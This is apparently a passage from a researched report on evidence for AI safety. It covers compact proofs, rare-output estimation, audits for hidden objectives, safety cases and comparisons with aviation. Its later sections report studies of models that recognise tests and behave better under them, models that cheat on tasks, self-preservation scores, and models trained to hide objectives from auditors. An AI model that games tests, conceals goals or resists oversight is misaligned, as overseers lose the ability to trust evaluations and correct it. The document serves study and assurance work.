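Most of these proofs concern inputs close to a known one, or a limited range of conditions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to give the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

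The model has one attention head, which sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. The researchers examined the model's parameters and found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. In a sequence containing 50 and 47, for example, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47. The head then copies mainly the number with the most weight to the output.

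They wanted to prove that

average accuracy ≥ b

with b as high as possible and the proof as short as possible. The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number would make it 64 times longer.

A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Attention produces a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can make the model's output wrong, a mixture of them can't either. For the sequence 50, 7, 31, 12, it is therefore enough to check simpler sequences such as 50, 7, 7, 12 and 50, 31, 31, 12. These contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, so there are roughly 64³ combinations to check.

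The shortest proofs also use the discovery about attention. Much smaller numbers receive very little weight, so these proofs can group them and treat each as if it did as much damage as the worst one. This reduces the number of combinations to roughly 64².

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
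| Use the full interpretation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding limits | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle quantities that vary together. Suppose two terms depend on the largest number in the sequence. A crude proof takes the worst value of each term separately, even if one is worst when the largest number is 10 and the other when it is 60. The better proof first moves most of the shared variation into one term. This doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

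Understanding the model therefore shortened the proof, but gaps in the researchers' understanding weakened the bound. The bounds were also tighter for models that fitted the interpretation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper, presents such proofs as a general way to judge explanations, because a more accurate and simpler explanation should give a better bound with less calculation. An assessor could use this method to compare two explanations of the same model without relying on how plausible they sound.

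The bounds are weak evidence of reliability. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, although the actual rate is about 0.08%. By the zero-failure rule, 64 random tests without a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence. Unlike the test results, the proof cannot be due to a lucky sample, but its limit is still far above one failure in a billion.

### Why small errors defeat large proofs

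The interpretation never accounts for everything in the weights. In the attention calculation, the pattern the researchers understood was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so the rest looked like faint noise. A proof still has to assume that this noise has the worst possible effect.

Worst-case noise grows quickly as errors add up. Suppose a calculation has 10,000 errors of 0.01, each either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1, but a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless someone can rule out that all the errors have the same sign.

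Worst-case errors built up in Gross and colleagues' proofs even though their model had only one layer. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together. They could simplify the product with little error, but when they simplified each matrix separately to save work, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. A large language model has dozens of layers in which these errors could build up.

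Later work has not removed this obstacle. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two elements of a 120-element mathematical group. Their proof was about three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. But these networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all is easy. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues that uses compact proofs.

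### Estimating rare outputs

One way to avoid worst-case noise is to assume that errors cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This produces an estimate instead of a proof, but the estimate might be much closer to the truth. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has pursued this approach. It hopes to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests.

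In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways to estimate how often a language model would choose a particular unlikely token next when given random text of a certain kind, such as computer code. They used models with one, two and four layers, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion inputs. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With that few runs, ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the token.

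In one method, called activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton divided the activations just before the output into two parts and treated the parts as independent. They could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs provided about 4 billion artificial combinations. They estimated the unlikely token's probability as the share of these combinations that would produce it.

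The other approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the unlikely token more probable. If the search produces an input x with probability q(x), and real use produces it with probability p(x), the estimate counts each success as

p(x)/q(x)

instead of 1. An input that the search produces 1,000 times too often therefore counts for a thousandth as much.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both it and extrapolation did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling uses the model's internals to search for inputs likely to cause the rare behavior, so its estimate depends on finding them. If a model misbehaved only when given a long secret password, the search would probably never find it, and the estimate would be far too low. The researchers remain interested in extrapolation because it might in principle detect that the model could misbehave, even if nobody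 found the password.

Neither estimate is a proof, because neither comes with a limit on its error. Activation extrapolation, for example, assumes that certain internal conditions occur independently. If two such conditions each occur once in 10,000 inputs but always occur together, the estimate is 10,000 times too low. Wu and Hilton could measure such errors because they had the true answer from 4 billion runs. An assessor who needed the method because they could not run enough samples would not have that check.

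The centre has since concentrated on the more basic problem of predicting a network's average output from its weights. Its researcher Eric Neyman wrote in a late 2025 update that the aim is to do this at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. That work concerned much simpler networks than today's language models. If it succeeds on those, researchers would still have to extend it to trained models and to rare events, and show how far the estimates can be trusted.

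### Guaranteed Safe AI

Even with better proof methods, researchers would still have to specify what to prove. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

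An aircraft-taxiing benchmark in the verification competition is a small example. The network steers using camera pictures. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures a camera might take, so the researchers attached a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. Several tools proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a wet taxiway if it cannot generate one.

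Writing the specification is the harder problem. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) that engineers cannot define every way a runway may look, so they collect millions of pictures instead. Harm is much harder to define than a runway. To prove that an AI's advice will never help someone make a weapon, researchers would need a mathematical description of dangerous advice, what the person already knows, and what they might do next.

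Andrew Dickson objects more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to the world only as far as its symbols describe the world correctly. Proving that a DNA sequence could not harm anyone would require an extremely detailed model of human biology and accurate data about the people exposed to it. No such model exists, and a faster proof tool would not provide one.

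Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. They also don't require a specification to capture everything people value, so it can be cautious and forbid many harmless actions. For instance, a laboratory could let an AI order only DNA sequences on an approved list. It would be fairly easy to prove that the AI never orders anything else, although people would still have to decide what belongs on the list. This approach seems to work well for systems that act through a narrow channel. It works less well for a general chatbot, which would lose most of its usefulness if it could use only approved sentences.

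### What a certifier could use now

Small networks with a few well-defined inputs are the strongest candidates for proof. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Engineers can state useful requirements for these networks, for example that the prediction must change in the right direction as a sensor reading worsens. Several tools settled all 62 cases. A proof of such a requirement could support a conformity claim today if the engineers qualified the tool or checked its proofs, allowed for rounding, and verified the version that will fly.

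If engineers could prove that a small network meets every safety requirement across its whole operational design domain, they could also use the proofs to justify a high probability of perfection. The remaining doubt would mostly be about whether the requirements were right, as with MCAS. Few of the competition's benchmarks come close to this. For example, many of the component-life properties cover only the area around one recorded set of sensor readings.

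A proof can show that small pixel changes to particular pictures will not alter an image network's result, even when the network has millions of parameters. Such proofs could supplement robustness tests, but they do not cover pictures that were not checked. Durand and colleagues note that most of these methods deal with pixel noise rather than changes in brightness or scale, which a landing system is much more likely to encounter. They also wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers could not handle real aerospace models. The VGGNet-16 result suggests that size alone is no longer the obstacle, at least for narrow properties.

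Neither compact proofs nor estimates of rare outputs can yet support a certification claim. Engineers might still search for rare outputs to find dangerous inputs, because anyone can confirm such an input by running the model on it.

The ordinary software around a large language model is probably the most practical thing to verify. Llama 3.3 70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, and nobody has formally defined the harms it must avoid. But engineers could prove, without understanding the model, that a simple filter passes only approved commands to a machine, whatever the model writes.

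## Can several kinds of evidence add up to a strong claim?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has no hidden objective, but an assessor might be able to show that one is very unlikely. This would also limit the probability that the model fails because of one, just as a program's probability of being perfect limits its probability of failure. The hard part is showing that a hidden objective is unlikely enough, because no single method of looking for one is very reliable.

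### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 1% of comparable models have a hidden objective, and an audit misses 10% of those. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have a hidden objective and the audit passes 100 of them. It also passes the 99,000 sound models, if it never raises a false alarm. An assessor who sees a clean audit should therefore put the probability of a hidden objective at 100 in 99,100, or about 0.1%. In general,

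odds after a clean audit = odds before × m ÷ (1 − f)

where m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 2% barely changes the result.

The bound on failure is then

P(model ever fails because of a hidden objective) ≤ P(model has one) ≈ 0.1%

Suppose combined evidence shows that a model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden objective after passing an audit. This claim covers every copy of the model for as long as anyone uses it, so it is much stronger than a limit of one failure per 1,000 prompts. But it doesn't cover other causes of failure. If developers released 40 models a year with audits this good, about one model with a hidden objective would get through every 25 years.

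To reach one in a million from the same starting figure, the miss rate must be about one in 10,000. The table shows how the answer changes with the starting figure. Its 42% column uses the miss rate of the best tool in the *AuditBench* study.

| Comparable models with a hidden objective | Probability after a clean audit that misses 42% | Probability after a clean audit that misses 10% | Miss rate needed to reach one in a million |
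|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1% | 0.42% | 0.10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.042% | 0.010% | 1 in 1,000 |

Starting at 1% instead of 10% helps about as much as cutting the audit's miss rate from 10% to 1%, so an assessor needs to justify the starting figure as carefully as the audit.

### Where the 1% could come from

Rushby suggests considering all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is then the chance that a program picked at random from this class is perfect. For a language model, the class might be all the models that the same training process could have produced from different random starting points. A developer could estimate the share with hidden objectives by training many of them, but this would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

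Past models are another possible source for the starting figure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, it would take 98 sound models in a row to bring the chance of a flaw in the next one down to 1%. Training methods change too fast for 98 models to be comparable, and nobody knows that the earlier models were sound. Someone would have had to audit them, probably with similar methods, so any kind of objective those methods cannot detect would be missing from both the starting figure and the new audit.

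That leaves expert judgement. Bishop and colleagues think experts are more comfortable judging whether a very simple system, with some formal verification, might be perfect than judging that a system too complex to be perfect will almost never fail. A large language model is not simple. If experts' estimates before the audit ranged from 0.1% to 10%, a clean result from the audit that misses 10% of cases would leave a probability between 0.01% and 1.1%, and an honest assessor would report the whole range.

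### Multiplying miss rates

An auditor might try to reach a miss rate of one in 10,000 by combining four weaker methods. If each misses 10% of flawed models, and the misses are independent, all four will miss the same model only once in 10,000. Testing each method on 29 flawed models, with no misses, would support the 10% figure. Testing the combination directly would take about 30,000 flawed models, so assuming independence allows far less testing. Combining the methods also produces more false alarms, because four methods that each wrongly flag 2% of sound models will together flag about 8%.

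Software engineers have tried the same shortcut. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the results or takes a vote. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports renewed interest because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed.

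The most famous test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared every result with a reference program's.

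The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. If failures were independent, these two would almost never have failed together.

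Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification caused any of the shared mistakes.

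Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs. The programs in the experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and all of them worked on one problem. Knight and Leveson also do not conclude that extra versions are useless. One program failed 936 times, but another was right on 611 of those cases. A system that failed only when both programs did would have had about a third as many failures as the first program alone. If their failures had been independent, the number would have fallen by a factor of more than 400.

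### Common causes of missed flaws

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it as two or more components failing concurrently because of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever exposes them all to that cause. In the anti-missile programs, one shared cause was a poor understanding of rounding errors.

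Auditing methods can be coupled in many ways. Researchers may develop them on the same test models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they refined their tools on 12 of the 56 *AuditBench* models. The same language model may label the data for a probe and judge whether an audit succeeded. Most methods also require prompting the model. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger for a model's bad behaviour, a red team will find nothing and a probe may have nothing to detect.

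A simple way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 recommends for hardware. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures affects all the components together and that the rest are independent. Applied to k auditing methods that each have a miss rate of m, it gives roughly

P(all k methods miss) = βm + ((1 − β)m)ᵏ

The table starts from a 1% probability that the model has a hidden objective and shows how likely one still is after every method finds nothing, assuming each method misses 10% of hidden objectives.

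| Number of methods | Remaining probability if misses are independent | Remaining probability if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,800 |

With a β of 10%, a second method helps a lot, a third helps a little, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Reaching one in a million would require a β below 0.1%, no matter how many of these methods were combined.

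There seems to be no published estimate of β for auditing methods, but the *AuditBench* results give some hints. In one setup, the auditing agent could also read transcripts from Petri, a separate agent that acts out test scenarios with the model. The auditing agent was slightly less successful overall in this setup (30.9%) than with ordinary chat alone (35.5%). But with Petri it identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, and models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. The two approaches therefore miss somewhat different flaws, which makes them more useful to combine.

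The most successful tool also did poorly on the models trained on example conversations, where the white-box tools barely helped. It worked in about 85% of audits of models trained on documents but only 58% of audits overall, which implies a rate of about 31% for the models trained on conversations.

Because of this pattern, multiplying the tools' average miss rates understates how often they all miss a flawed model, even if the tools have nothing else in common. If ten tools each had these two success rates and were independent of one another within each group, they would all miss about one flawed model in 90. An auditor who multiplied their ten average miss rates of 42% together would expect only about one in 6,000. The actual rate is higher because nearly all of these shared misses would be among the harder models.

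Auditors also cannot establish independence with a small test. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the chance of both programs failing in the same hour would be about one in ten billion. If the true rate of joint failure were 1,000 times higher, a 100-year test would still probably show none, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

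Agreement between methods is not good evidence of accuracy either. Knight and Leveson point out that some earlier experiments treated an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed, so a mistake that both made could go unnoticed. A developer who checked a probe only against an audit could miss shared mistakes in the same way.

### Combinations that work

Two pieces of evidence can support each other well if one rules out what the other leaves open. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Alone, this supports a bound of only about 1% on the probability of failure per demand, because if the expert is wrong, the system might always fail. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.06%. The first demand would have exposed a system that always fails, so a short test removes most of the remaining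 doubt.

White-box evidence and testing could work together like this for ordinary faults. With hidden objectives, the remaining doubt is that a model may behave well in tests and badly later, which even 50 million clean tests would not rule out.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine two kinds of evidence to estimate a classifier's probability of failure. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each, and weight these estimates by how often real use falls in each region. For instance, if 90% of use falls in regions with an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% in regions with an error rate of 2%, the overall rate is 0.29%. They use the result in a safety case, where the classifier's targets come from a hazard analysis of the whole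 system. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

Combining the two kinds of evidence works because they measure different parts of the same calculation, so nobody has to assume that two detectors fail independently. It also doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. An assessor could not use this approach for a hidden objective without knowing which inputs trigger it and how often those inputs occur.

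### The dispute over behavioural and internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during a test produces the same results as a model that has none. In the calculation above, the miss rate for a model that conceals its objective is 100%, and a clean result does not change the assessor's probability. They accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias, for robustness, and for the presence of a capability, but not for the absence of deception or hidden objectives.

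Tests of a model's output can miss changes inside the model. In research on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the reading from a probe for the intention to refuse a request fell sharply partway through the reasoning. Someone who read only the final answer would not know that the model had been close to refusing.

The opposing view is that good behavioural evaluations, organised into a safety case, give regulators probabilistic bounds they can act on, as in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu agree when a claim can be broken down into measurable properties, but reply that for hidden objectives, the bound covers only what the model does under test.

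*AuditBench* offers some support for the behavioural side. Its best tools were behavioural, and they often exposed behaviours that the models had been trained not to admit. A real model might be equally bad at hiding things, in which case the miss rate would be well below 100%. However, these models had been trained only not to confess, and some still flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary conversation. A model that recognised an audit and behaved perfectly until it ended would be much harder to catch.

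Others would avoid the question through AI control, which means designing the deployment so that even a model with a hidden objective could do little harm. The filter that passes only approved commands is a simple example. Seth and Sankarapu consider AI control complementary, because it limits risk only while the safeguards work, and laws often require evidence about the model itself.

Critics of internal evidence say that the methods are immature, and that an outside verifier could reproduce a probe's result even if the probe had nothing to do with what makes the model safe. Seth and Sankarapu take the second point especially seriously, so they require the three kinds of internal evidence in their pilot to agree. That helps, but the three are far from independent. They all come from one model and one developer's code, and they concern the same definition of the behaviour. The before-and-after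 comparison may also track the same direction that the probe found.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. They would also do so if trials showed that their three kinds of internal evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling safe models from dangerous ones. *AuditBench* provides slight support for this second possibility, but it tested different white-box tools and included no safe models.

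A better argument for internal evidence may be that it fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. Behavioural tests miss models that act well under observation, while probes miss flaws that differ from their training examples. To escape detection, a model would have to act well under observation and also have flaws unlike those examples, which should be rarer than either alone. Nobody has measured β, which represents how much rarer.

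### Confidence in AI safety cases

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer might make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm; in a control argument, that safeguards would prevent it; and in a trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause the harm but will not. Interpretability is most useful for the trustworthiness argument, which depends on what the model is trying to do.

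Barrett and colleagues studied an inability argument, which claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. They took a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true, and asked how confident a developer would need to be in each one to have 95% confidence in the whole. The answer was 99.3%, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same result, because seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. Adding does not require the components to be independent. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 100 of them, each would need about 99.95%.

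The clean audit from the start of this section leaves a doubt of 0.1%, which is well within the doubt allowed for one of the seven components, provided the assessor could defend the 1% starting figure and the 10% miss rate. If the target for the whole argument were a doubt of one in a million, each component could have a doubt of only about one in seven million.

Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it. The developer would then need only one of them to be sound, but would also have to show that they do not share a mistake. The developer could also make a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and be more confident in it.

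Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with a version of the Delphi method in which language models replace the usual panel of human experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the models' reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But language models learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them could agree on a wrong answer for the same reason that the students in California and Virginia did.

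In their experience, putting numbers on confidence was difficult, but trying can improve a safety case by showing where the doubts are. They knew of no standard method for frontier AI, and left open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. Seth and Sankarapu see safety cases as a structure that could hold white-box evidence in a future trial, so for them this use is still mostly a plan.

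## Where does the comparison with safety-critical engineering fail?

Failure-rate limits, tool qualification and safety cases come from industries that decide what a product is for before they build it. Developers of general-purpose language models don't decide this in advance, and they replace their models every few months. The models may also behave differently in tests than in use. How much these differences matter depends on how people use a model, and in some ways neural networks are easier to study than aircraft.

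### Unknown uses and surroundings

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because hazards depend on the software's surroundings.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a neural network that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's electronics. If it finds no lights, the failure has no safety effect in ordinary cabin lighting but is hazardous in emergency lighting. If it mistakes another device for a light and operates it, it could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. A certificate for the network alone would have to ignore these differences in severity.

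The developer of a language model rarely knows the environment in which it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the first five of their eight steps, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, to the companies that build applications on the model. This could work for a hospital's note-taking program, but it helps much less with a chatbot that untrained members of the public can use for anything.

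Nuclear engineers deal with the endless variety of possible hazards by choosing "design basis events", the worst credible cases of each kind, such as the largest object that might hit the reactor building. A building that survives this impact should survive smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the same idea for AI but think it may be hard to list enough events. Prompts also have no obvious order of severity. A model may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions but answer a politely disguised one.

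An airliner has a limited range of speeds, altitudes and weights, and its behaviour mostly changes gradually within that range, so a flight test helps engineers predict how it will behave in nearby conditions. A language model can reverse its answer after a minor change of wording, so a test on one prompt is a less reliable guide to similar prompts. A developer could restore some limits on the model's operating conditions by accepting only forms with a few fields and allowing only a fixed set of commands, but the product would no longer be general-purpose.

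*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes a smaller improvement. A company's instructions for a model are an ordinary document, so a reviewer could check whether they define success, limit the task and explain how people will verify the results. Zietsman is promoting his own scheme for judging such documents. Even so, complete instructions would give testers something definite to test, although they would not show that the model follows them.

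### Designs that change

Aviation evidence applies to one design, but outsiders testing an AI model may not have the version that the developer releases. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this early version was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a more capable version errs on the safe side when the test is for dangerous capabilities, but the results of a probe fitted to the early version's activations could be useless for the released model.

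A developer could easily freeze a model, though. A file of weights doesn't corrode, and a checksum shows whether anyone has altered it, so engineers can be more certain that two copies of a model are identical than that two valves are. The obstacles are mainly commercial, since customers want the newest version and an old one lacks the latest safety fixes. Even with frozen weights, the system changes if someone connects the model to new tools.

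Developers who publish their weights have less control over how their models are changed. *AuditBench* turned one open model into 56 versions with hidden behaviours, and others could do the same without telling anyone.

### The missing accident record

Aviation regulators based their limits on accident rates, and decades of flying have since tested their methods. Nobody has a comparable record for language models. Even a good record would not determine what risk to accept, because people tolerate some risks more than others. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that the risk of death from autonomous vehicles should be 100 times lower than from human drivers.

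A new type of aircraft also starts without a record. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, explains how confidence can grow in service. The probability that software survives n flight hours is

P(no failure in n hours) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that it has no faults and q is the chance that faulty software fails in any one hour. If p is above 0.9, then r clean hours can support a useful prediction for up to about 10r hours in total, even under the worst assumptions about q. Flight tests therefore only have to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then support a prediction for a larger fleet, and regulators can ground the aircraft if something goes wrong.

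An AI developer could copy this by releasing a model to larger and larger groups. Four tenfold increases would take it from 100,000 clean conversations to a billion. But the developer would first have to justify 90% confidence that the model has no relevant fault, which nobody can do for a large language model. A model that behaved well until it had wide access would also pass every early stage.

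### Models that recognise tests

A valve closes the same way during an inspection as in an emergency. But a language model receives a description of its situation as input, which may contain signs of a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues then measured directly how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models are catching up.

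These figures measure what models can do when asked, but a model may never do it unprompted during ordinary work. The transcripts of ordinary use also came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's real traffic.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what its activations contain. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign that the model recognized a test. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Either the models register tests without mentioning them, or the probe partly detects a difference in style between benchmark questions and chat.

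The main question for a safety claim is whether behaviour changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two 2025 findings, one by OpenAI and Apollo and one by Anthropic, that models misbehaved more after researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. The tests had therefore made those models look safer than they were.

More recent results are mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's study of how often six models heeded warnings. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice informally tested the effect of adding one line to a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable models often cheat.

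| Model | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six models | A test instead of similar real use | Heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Researchers suppressed test awareness | Self-preservation score barely changed |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Researchers strengthened test awareness | Self-preservation score fell from 56.7% to 39.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | A line said the task was part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
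| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same line | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |

The six models did worse in the test than in real cases, though the two were only approximately matched. This was possibly because the models often misjudged the test's purpose. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, similarly found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability rather than safety. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

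Anthropic has begun to look inside its models for the effect of evaluation awareness. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. An assessor can't tell whether 43% is alarming without knowing the direction and size of the effect. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

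Researchers can suppress the activations linked to a model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test, which no inspector can do with a human pilot. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that this intervention may also directly affect whether the model refuses requests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing test awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse. One of Anthropic's explanations, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the intervention removed a safeguard that would also work in real use.

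Hsu and Arnesen avoided this problem by comparing tests with records of real use. This method requires people to have used the model already, so it suits common failures better than catastrophic ones.

### Harm without an agreed limit

A plane crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so regulators know roughly how bad the worst case is. Advanced AI has no agreed worst case. Suppose a regulator cared only about expected deaths and accepted a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an accident that kills 300 people. The equivalent rate for an accident that killed all 8 billion people would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour. Many people would want an even lower rate, since nobody would be left to recover.

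Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to define "catastrophic" and "existential" carefully, and to distinguish harms that society can't recover from at tolerable cost, such as the leak of a secret, from those it can. They also warn that minor harms may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

Engineers can sometimes make a harm impossible, so they don't have to show that its probability is tiny. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. The best answer is that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The ACAS Xu network can only choose among five advisories, so it cannot design a virus. A developer can make this kind of argument about a language model only while the model is too weak to do the harm or lacks access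 to the tools it would need.

### What neural networks make easier

A developer can read every weight in a neural network and record every activation, whereas inspectors can't watch every part of a valve during an emergency. If the software, hardware and random choices are the same, the developer can also replay a run exactly, change one activation, and see what happens, which crash investigators can't do with a flight.

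When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side of the direction they had found for test awareness, models talked more about being tested, by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Engineers have no comparable way to adjust one idea in a pilot's mind. But stronger pushes sometimes made a model return empty responses.

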